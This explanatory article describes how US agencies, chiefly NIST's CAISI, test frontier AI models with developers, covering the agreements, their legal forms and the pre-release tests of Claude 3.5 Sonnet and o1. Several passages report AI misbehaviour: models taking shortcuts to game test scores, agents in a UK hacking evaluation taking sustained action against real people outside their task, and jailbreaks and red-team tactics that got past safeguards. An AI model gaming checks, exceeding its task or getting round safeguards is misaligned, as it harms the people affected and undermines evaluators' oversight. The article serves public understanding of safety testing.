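# Joint research and testing of AI models by the US government and AI developers

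## The parties and what they test

In the United States, government agencies and the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test advanced models together and do joint research on safeguards against misuse. The companies take part by agreement and are almost never legally required to. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has the model, the engineers who trained it and records of how people use it, while the government has specialists in weapons, disease and computer intrusion, some of whose knowledge is secret. Most of the civilian work runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards.

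The testers are mainly interested in frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. That level keeps rising, so models that qualified in 2024 no longer do. Officials who need a firmer definition have used different thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 placed reporting duties on companies that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a classified threshold of hacking ability instead. A company can count operations before it has finished training, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A threshold of ability is closer to the actual concern, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it meets the threshold.

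### Capabilities and safeguards

One test checks whether a chatbot without safeguards could help a user make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. Another checks whether the version the company offers to the public would give that help when asked. A chatbot can do well on one test and badly on the other.

A capability evaluation tests what a model could do. Biologists write tasks with answers they can grade, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and the testers run the model on them many times. They compare its score with the scores of experts and of beginners using a search engine. The comparison with beginners matters because a chatbot that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. A more expensive design directly measures how much the chatbot helps beginners. If 10 of 100 beginners complete a harmless stand-in for the task with ordinary web access, and 25 of another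 100 complete it with both web access and the chatbot, the chatbot's "uplift" is 15 percentage points. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is cheaper and more common. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, released one called DualChem in October 2026, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as an aid for agencies that need to judge a model's risk in chemistry.

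Capability scores can be too low or too high. The public version of a chatbot may refuse to answer, and a refusal scores zero even if the model knows the answer. Testers therefore want a version without refusal training and filters, which for most leading American models only the developer can supply. Clumsy prompts or missing tools also lower the score, so a low result is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. A score can be too high when the model finds a shortcut to the answer and skips the work that the test was meant to measure. CAISI's researchers have written about this kind of cheating on the centre's blog.

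"Would it help?" is a question about safeguards, which are any measures to stop a model from being misused or from acting harmfully. The developer can train the chatbot to refuse the pathogen question, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and reserve some functions for customers whose identity it has checked. Many developers also add a classifier, a separate program that identifies dangerous conversations so that the company can block or review them.

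Because real misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless conversations. Suppose 100 of ten million daily conversations are real attempts to misuse biology. A classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations are dangerous. Blocking them all would turn away roughly a hundred students and vaccine researchers for every would-be attacker, but making the classifier less sensitive would let more attackers through. A test therefore has to measure both missed attacks and false alarms, using realistic harmless questions as well as dangerous ones.

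Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. A red team working on the pathogen question might pose as a public health laboratory, split the request into innocent-looking pieces, or put it in code. One success proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failure shows only that this team didn't find a way with the skills and time it had. A team that knows how the safeguards work can search faster, which is one practical reason for a government team to work with the developer rather than attack the public product from outside.

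Both kinds of test can take place before a model's public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. This timing works fairly well for evaluating capabilities, since most of what a model can do is settled once training ends. It works less well for testing safeguards, because developers often keep adjusting filters until the last days before release and outsiders invent new attacks afterwards. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the classifier. For a downloadable model, finding out whether it could help with a harmful task therefore comes close to settling whether it would.

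Capability and safeguard test results need to be interpreted together. A chatbot that knows too little biology to help an attacker poses little biological risk, even if it never refuses a request. Once it knows enough, nearly all the protection comes from its safeguards, so a developer that has tested only for capability doesn't know whether it has contained the danger it found.

### Regulation, purchase, audits and foreign models

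In joint research, a developer gives government testers access that the public does not have, and the two sides exchange findings. Four other activities involve some of the same people and sometimes the same tests.

A regulator could require an AI developer to prove that its safeguards work, and could fine the company or keep its product off the market. Government testers in a voluntary arrangement have none of these powers, and the company may release its model whatever they find. The Trump administration prefers the voluntary approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Executive Order 14409 gave the security agencies a larger part in testing but does not require licences or approval before release, according to the Congressional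 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Biden's 2023 order combined compulsory and voluntary measures. It required companies to report the results of certain safety tests to the government, but the government's own testing of their models remained voluntary.

The government also buys AI models, which is a different relationship from joint testing. A department that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it does the job, protects the department's data and is worth the price. The purchase contract does not oblige anyone to test whether the chatbot would help a member of the public work with a dangerous pathogen. Some firms both sell to the government and take part in its testing. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer may well cooperate with government testers partly to stay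 on good terms with a large buyer, which would make its cooperation less voluntary than it looks.

Companies also commission audits from private firms, which they choose and pay, and they usually decide what the auditor may examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations and on vendors the companies pick. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI also tests models and no developer pays its staff. The criticism is fairer if it concerns what outsiders can check, since CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A company can also refuse access to a government tester that needs its permission to see a model, just as it can with an auditor it hires.

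CAISI can test a foreign model without the developer's permission when the weights are public. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI then assessed the model. With the weights, testers can remove the model's refusals themselves and take as long as they like. However, they do not get access before release, and the developer does not tell them how it trained the model or what it plans to change. They also have no standing arrangement for getting the weaknesses they find fixed.

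### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US arrangement grew out of voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023 from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies pledged to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, for dangers including biological and cyber risks. The commitments did not create a government body to do the testing, and they carried no penalty of their own.

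Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Besides creating the reporting duties, he directed NIST to write guidelines for evaluation and red-teaming. Two days later, while governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024.

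Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In another order that month, he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the rescinded one (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He explained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards.

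How much changed besides the name is debatable. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson was largely right about the testing of American models, because Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations, and left the institute within NIST. Its international role changed more. In November 2024 the institute had hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Lutnick's list of CAISI's duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards.

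The centre was renamed again in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The term may therefore cover software as simple as a spam filter, whereas outside government "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect far beyond any human one.

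Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. That period ended on 28 November. Wiley Rein's lawyers expect problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards, which would affect a centre that helps to write standards sooner than most agencies. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use on several departments' websites in December. CAISSI's own page still refers to a "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2. Most of the centre's work since 2025 carries the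 older name, and CAISI here means the centre under either name.

### CAISI's mandate and the other agencies

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's present duties. CAISI is industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works with other NIST staff on security guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

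CAISI also compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign models, and checks adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system misbehave. It develops test methods and carries out evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It keeps the international role that Lutnick gave it. The list of duties is the same as the one he issued in June 2025, except that it uses "SI" in place of "AI" and changes a few references to other parts of NIST. None of the duties gives CAISI the power to demand a model or delay its release.

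Other agencies cover much of what falls outside CAISI's unclassified work. CAISI's biologists can grade a chatbot's answers about a pathogen against published science, but for some weapons the knowledge needed to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has that knowledge for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the corresponding expertise in hacking, and its director decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of services such as power and water defend their systems.

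The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. Its head, Sean Cairncross, has also gained influence over CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to manage the centre jointly with him. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

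## The agreements between government and developers

Under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer lets specialists from a government body examine its models, often before release, and the specialists tell the developer what they find. The agreement stays in place from one model to the next, so the two sides do not have to renegotiate access, secrecy and contacts each time.

CAISI has announced such agreements with five developers. It reached the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST does not appear to have published any of the agreements, so most of what outsiders know about their terms comes from two short press releases and a remark by a spokesperson.

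### From two companies to five

The institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to get access to the company's "major new models" before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

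The companies offered the institute access to their models in exchange for advice. NIST's announcement does not commit them to follow the advice or to delay a release until it arrives. NIST also did not explain which models count as "major", or how long before release the testers would get them. Testers could run a prepared set of questions in a week, but they would probably need longer to find a new way around a classifier and check that the fix works.

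The Trump administration kept both agreements and renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with the three new companies. It also said that CAISI had revised the earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions to the centre and America's AI Action Plan, the White House's AI strategy of July 2025. NIST did not say which clauses changed.

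The two press releases suggest a shift in emphasis. In 2024 NIST wrote mainly about safety and ways to reduce risk. In 2026 it wrote about national security, and it listed an understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits to the government. The second release does not mention the British institute, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still describes a memorandum between the two institutes on sharing research and model testing, so the omission does not mean the cooperation has ended.

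In 2026, NIST described the testing in more practical detail than it had two years earlier. It said developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

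Press accounts made the companies' commitments under the new agreements sound firmer than NIST did. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, for example, reports that three companies agreed to submit new models to government scientists before release. NIST wrote that CAISI "will conduct" evaluations before release and that the agreements "enable" them, but it did not say the companies must hand over every model. The word "frequently" also implies that developers sometimes keep the safeguards on. Determining how much the companies have promised would require the text of the agreements.

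The legal form of the newer agreements is uncertain for the same reason. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding (MOUs). In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs". For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST used only the word "agreements". These may well be memoranda too, since NIST presented them as building on the earlier ones, but they could also be cooperative research agreements, which are more formal contracts governed by their own statute.

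### The deleted announcement and later agreements

The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link led to an error message on the afternoon of Monday 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's site. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. It is unclear whether the department ever restored the announcement, but a copy saved on the day of release preserves the wording.

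The deletion does not seem to have ended the testing, since two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that the centre was continuing to test frontier models. But the episode shows that most of the public record rests only on web pages. If the department had published a signed contract, removing the press release would have mattered much less.

Meta, which owns Facebook, was not on the list of five. In June 2026 the administration was pressing the company to submit its models for voluntary review, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the only major US developer that had not agreed to reviews. Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a testing agreement since then. A company under such pressure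 can legally refuse, but it may not want to annoy an administration whose decisions affect the rest of its business.

Meta did join two broader arrangements that the White House organised. On 4 August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies to review a framework for vetting frontier models before release, which officials had drafted under Executive Order 14409. Fortune (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Two days later, Fortune reported that those attending had agreed to the framework but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10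 September.

The second arrangement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and the chip designer Nvidia signed without having announced a testing agreement. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These are mostly checks that companies arrange for themselves, and hiring an auditor does not give CAISI's testers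 access to a company's next model.

CAISI has also made agreements with organisations that supply methods instead of models. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. That month it also began working with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions both partnerships. The work with OpenMined could matter to developers because a company may be more willing to allow a test if the testers never need to hold its data.

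### How a cooperative research agreement works

Congress created the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, in 1986 so that federal laboratories could do research with companies, universities and other outside parties. The rules, in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, cover any field, from vaccines to metal alloys, and Congress did not write them with AI testing in mind.

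If NIST and a developer want to build a better classifier for dangerous questions about biology, they must first describe the research and show that it fits the laboratory's mission. The Department of Commerce can let the laboratory's director sign for the government. If the head of the department wants a chance to reject or change the agreement, the agreement must allow 30 days for this, and a rejection requires a written explanation. Laboratories that contractors run for the government, including most of the Department of Energy's, go through a longer approval procedure.

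Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* provision, the government and the company may each provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property. The company may also provide money, but the government may not give money to the company. In the example, NIST might contribute two biologists and a secure computer room, and the developer might contribute engineers and a version of its model that does not refuse requests, and pay to run it.

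The laboratory may use the company's money to hire people for the project, and these hires do not count towards the agency's staff limits. This would let a small centre like CAISI grow quickly, but the company being tested would be paying the testers. The law requires agencies to review their conflict-of-interest rules before they use these powers, but it does not forbid such payments. CAISI is in fact publicly funded.

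#### Who owns an invention

If one of the developer's engineers invents something alone during the project, the developer may keep the patent. In exchange, it normally gives the government a free and irrevocable licence to use the invention for research and other government purposes. The licence is non-exclusive, so the developer can still sell the invention or license it to others.

If a NIST employee makes or helps to make an invention, NIST must give the developer the option of an exclusive licence for a field of use agreed in advance. NIST can also transfer the patent to the developer, or give up the government's claim to ownership before the work starts. In each case the government keeps its own right to use the invention anywhere in the world.

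This bargain makes sense for a new alloy, because a company may not pay to develop a product that its rivals can copy. It suits safeguards less well. If government biologists helped to invent a classifier that caught far more attempts at misuse, one developer could hold exclusive rights to it in chatbots, even though the public would be safer if every developer used it. As a partial remedy, the law lets the government require a developer that holds the patent or an exclusive licence to license a responsible applicant on reasonable terms, and grant the licence itself if the developer refuses. The government may do this only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the developer is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need, and the developer can appeal and then go to court.

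#### How long results stay secret

The secrecy rules depend on where the information came from. A trade secret or confidential business information that the developer brings to the project stays protected, and the law sets no end date for that protection. For example, NIST could not publish the design of the developer's existing classifier, however many years had passed.

The laboratory may withhold information from the joint work for up to five years after the work produces it, but only if the information would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had the company supplied it. The protection can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records. If the project found a way around the classifier in March 2027, NIST could keep the method secret until March 2032. Few of today's models are likely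 to be in use by then, so five years could easily cover a model's whole commercial life.

The agency can extend the total to 30 years if the information, such as nuclear technology, could reasonably need that long to reach the market. A flaw in a chatbot's refusals does not obviously qualify, since no one is trying to turn it into a product. The five-year protection is also optional, because the U.S. Code lets the laboratory withhold joint results but does not require it to. A developer that wants confidentiality and a laboratory that wants to publish must therefore each negotiate for those terms.

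### Memoranda and procurement contracts

A memorandum of understanding is much simpler. The two sides write down what they intend to do, usually without meaning to create duties a court could enforce. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding". A memorandum comes with no patent rules, and either side can normally withdraw.

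A procurement contract is at the other extreme. The government pays for goods or services, and the company has to deliver them. The statute on cooperative research expressly excludes such contracts, so an agency cannot classify a purchase of chatbot subscriptions as joint research.

| | Memorandum of understanding | Cooperative research agreement | Procurement contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recording what both sides intend | Joint research on a specified subject | Buying goods or services |
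| Money | Usually none | Company may pay the laboratory, but not the reverse | Government pays the company |
| Inventions | Whatever the parties agree | Statute gives rights to both sides | Contract and procurement rules decide |
| Secrecy of joint results | No special exemption | Up to 5 years, in some cases 30 | Contract and general law decide |
| Broken promises | Usually no legal remedy | Possible claim under the signed terms | Damages or termination |

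The form of the agreement affects how test results are protected from disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets that the government obtains from a company, so a developer's own documents have some protection whatever the form of the agreement. Test results are different because government staff produce them. Section 3710a treats joint results as if the company had supplied them. A memorandum can include a promise of confidentiality, but two parties cannot create an exemption from a public records law by agreement. To keep results produced under a memorandum secret, they would have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for classified information.

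A developer worried about leaks therefore has some reason to prefer a cooperative research agreement. But a memorandum is quicker to write and easier to change, and it avoids negotiations over patents that may never be filed. NIST has not explained in its announcements why it chose memoranda for Anthropic and OpenAI. Speed seems a plausible reason, because the AI Safety Institute had existed for less than a year.

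### Unpublished terms

The public knows the names of the five companies and the general purpose of the work. NIST has also disclosed that testing can happen before and after release, that other agencies may take part, and that developers often remove safeguards for the testers. It has not disclosed the terms that would show how independent the testers are.

One unpublished term is control over publication. A company might have the right to read a report before CAISI releases it, to remove trade secrets from it, or to block it. A right to remove trade secrets would be ordinary in any research contract, but a right to block reports would make CAISI's findings much less useful to outsiders. Another unpublished term is the form of access. Testers can work independently if they have a copy of the model's weights. If they have to send questions to the company's servers instead, they depend on the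 company for continued access, and the company may be able to see what they ask.

The announcements also leave out how much notice the testers get, how either side can end the agreement, and whether CAISI may tell one developer about a weakness it found in another's model. Sharing such findings could matter a good deal for safety, because a trick that defeats one company's filters may also work on its rivals'. But the first company may regard the trick as confidential.

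There are good reasons to keep parts of the agreements secret. A published schedule of tests could help a company prepare its model for them, and details of classified work could help an attacker. These reasons do not apply to clauses on who may publish or how to end the agreement. If the newer agreements are cooperative research agreements, the law requires NIST to keep a record of them but does not require it to publish the record.

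### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

NIST has used the more formal contract with a much larger group. In November 2023 it invited organisations to join a consortium that would help the new institute write guidelines. Organisations sent NIST a letter of interest, and those it accepted had to sign a consortium version of the cooperative research agreement (Federal Register, 2023).

Membership was open to any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, and members paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat. The consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, and NIST later counted more than 280. The fee is an ordinary use of the rule that the outside party may pay the laboratory. If 280 members paid, the fees would total $280,000 a year, roughly enough for one or two specialists.

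The consortium's members were to work on guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluation, risk management, security and the watermarking of synthetic content (marking text, images or sound so that others can tell that a machine made them). During 2024 NIST published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI and a report on synthetic content, both subjects that the consortium covered. But Biden's executive order had required work on these subjects anyway, and NIST also took comments from the public, so it is hard to tell from these documents how much the members contributed.

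The consortium first met in person in December 2024, ten months after its launch. Six weeks later Trump rescinded the order behind it. The group continued to exist, but NIST told prospective members in 2026 that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests the group had done little for some time.

On 29 May 2026 NIST announced that its AI safety group would become the NIST AI Consortium, and invited new members to apply. NIST says the consortium now concentrates on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Its subjects include agriculture, healthcare, forensic science, cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and secure data centres, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. Existing members do not have to reapply, but NIST may ask them to sign amendments that reflect the new direction.

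A large consortium is well suited to writing guidelines, because a common method for testing chatbots is more useful if many companies accept it, and their engineers can point out where a draft would fail in practice. But the consortium is a poor place to discuss an unrepaired weakness in one company's unreleased model, since its members include that company's competitors. The two-party agreements let the government and the company discuss such a weakness privately. NIST required even a university or small firm to sign a formal research contract to join the consortium, yet Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to their unreleased models under agreements that neither side could enforce.

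### If a company releases a dangerous model anyway

Suppose CAISI's biologists test a model two weeks before its launch. They find that it gives beginners real help with a dangerous pathogen and that its classifier misses most requests for such help. They warn the developer. Its managers interpret the results differently or fear losing customers to a rival, so they release the model on schedule.

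If a developer refuses to delay a launch after CAISI warns that its model could aid a biological attack, CAISI could keep trying to persuade it. CAISI could take the warning to more senior people, offer to test a fix, and examine the model again after release, which the agreements allow. Few companies want their chatbot used in a biological attack, so the developer might still add a stricter filter within days. But as Transformer notes, no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

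A lawsuit over the release would probably fail. A court cannot enforce a memorandum that neither side meant to be binding. A cooperative research agreement would give CAISI a stronger claim if the developer had withheld engineers or equipment it had promised, but launching a product would not break that promise. The government can license inventions made under the agreement for health or safety reasons, but that power does not let it take a model off the market. The parties could write a promise to delay a release into a binding contract, but no public description of the five agreements mentions such a promise.

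CAISI could also warn the public, if the confidentiality terms allowed it. It might publish its conclusion that the model is dangerous but leave out the developer's trade secrets and any instructions that would help an attacker. It is unknown whether the agreements permit even this. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so a warning would need White House approval as well as technical evidence.

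Other agencies would probably hear about the problem sooner than the public. CAISI could raise it in the TRAINS Taskforce or with the White House officials who help manage the centre. Some parts of the government have powers that CAISI does not, under laws that do not depend on any testing agreement. In 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI would contribute evidence, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened to the two models.

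The warning could still hurt the developer later if someone used the model in an attack. The victims might sue, and a written warning from government biologists would be damaging evidence that the company knew of the danger. But the victims would first have to learn about the warning, which again depends on who can see CAISI's findings.

Finally, CAISI could end the agreement. This would be a weak threat, because the developer could keep selling its current model, while CAISI would lose early access to the next one, which might be more dangerous.

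## Testing models before and after release

A joint test begins when a developer gives government testers access to a model, usually for a limited period before its release. The testers choose tasks, run a trial round to find faults in their set-up, run the full test and tell the developer what they found. They may test the model again once it is public. The most detailed public account of this procedure dates from late 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested two models with UK AISI. One was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the institutes published a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

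### The steps of a joint test

The testers choose tasks for each danger that concerns them. For hacking, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a secret string of characters, the flag. A computer can score these automatically by checking the string the model submits. UK AISI also wrote private challenges for particular kinds of misuse, such as redirecting victims to an internet address that the attacker controls. For biology, CAISI used multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. CAISI's subjects now include chemical weapons, but neither of the 2024 tests had a chemistry part.

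In many of the tasks, the model works as an agent, using software tools over a series of steps. The testers' program sends the model the task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command. The program runs it on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back for the next step. In CAISI's hacking tests of OpenAI's o1, an attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or had written 100 messages.

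Before the full run, staff try out the set-up on separate practice tasks and read what the model did. A model can fail a hacking task because it doesn't know how to break in, or because it formats its commands in a way the testers' program can't read. The testers want to remove the second kind of failure, since a real user would soon learn to avoid it. Some faults still show up only later. UK AISI's staff found that Claude had sometimes obtained the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and they counted those answers as correct by hand.

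Both institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before the models came out. NIST published the results for the upgraded Claude four weeks after Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and published the o1 results 13 days after that model's release. The institutes also planned longer tests after release, because millions of users will discover more than testers can in a few weeks.

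### What each kind of access can reveal

Testers with an ordinary customer's account see the product as the public will, including its filters. They can test its safeguards, but when they get a refusal, they may not be able to tell whether the model could have answered.

Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, which help with this problem, but a high score on one does not show how easily the public could get the same help from the released model. A low score can also mislead if the developer has removed only some of the safeguards. For example, switching off a classifier leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and testers may mistake a refusal for a lack of capability.

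Testers with early access also risk examining a version that differs from the final product. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that the version they received lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their software to help the model recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

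Testers with a copy of the model's weights could run a more demanding test by retraining the model on dangerous tasks and measuring what a thief with money and skilled engineers might get it to do. NIST does not appear to have said whether any American developer allows this.

After a model's release, testers have no launch deadline to meet, and they can try tricks that users have invented since then. They can also draw on evidence of real misuse, which isn't available before release. Most of that evidence is in the developer's records of conversations, so the testers still depend on the developer's cooperation. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model when testers find a problem.

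Some testing starts much earlier than the last weeks before a launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both bodies access "at various stages of model development". Early testing gives a developer more time to fix what the testers find. It may also be necessary if a company uses a powerful model internally for months before selling it. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems.

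Removing safeguards can make a test dangerous. OpenAI has described a UK AISI hacking evaluation in which the testers switched off the classifiers to measure the underlying capability. They also gave the agents internet access, so the agents had an attacker's usual tools. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). NIST has since issued practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

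### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's staff can score a hacking challenge, but they may not know whether a model that solves it would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, so they turn to other agencies for that judgment. In late 2024 the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. The Department of Energy is heavily represented, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that it was one of ten national laboratories to join (PNNL, 2024).

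The members lend the taskforce their specialists and technical facilities. They also work together on new test methods, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, as MeriTalk reported when the taskforce began.

In the o1 test, for example, specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the hacking attempts by o1 and the comparison models. They commented on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what each model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real intrusions. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. NIST did not describe these people as members of the taskforce, but they all came from agencies that belong to it.

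The experts' opinions can reveal risks that automatic scoring misses. A model might solve few challenges but be very good at one step that slows down real attackers, and the average score would hide this. However, the published report on o1 includes the scores and describes the experts' work only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts were more worried than the scores suggest.

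### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

CAISI and UK AISI tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards and in most cases got past them with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

The institutes compared each new model with models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison when they tested o1. If a new model is no better at hacking than one that has been public for months, releasing it probably adds little hacking risk. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

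| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
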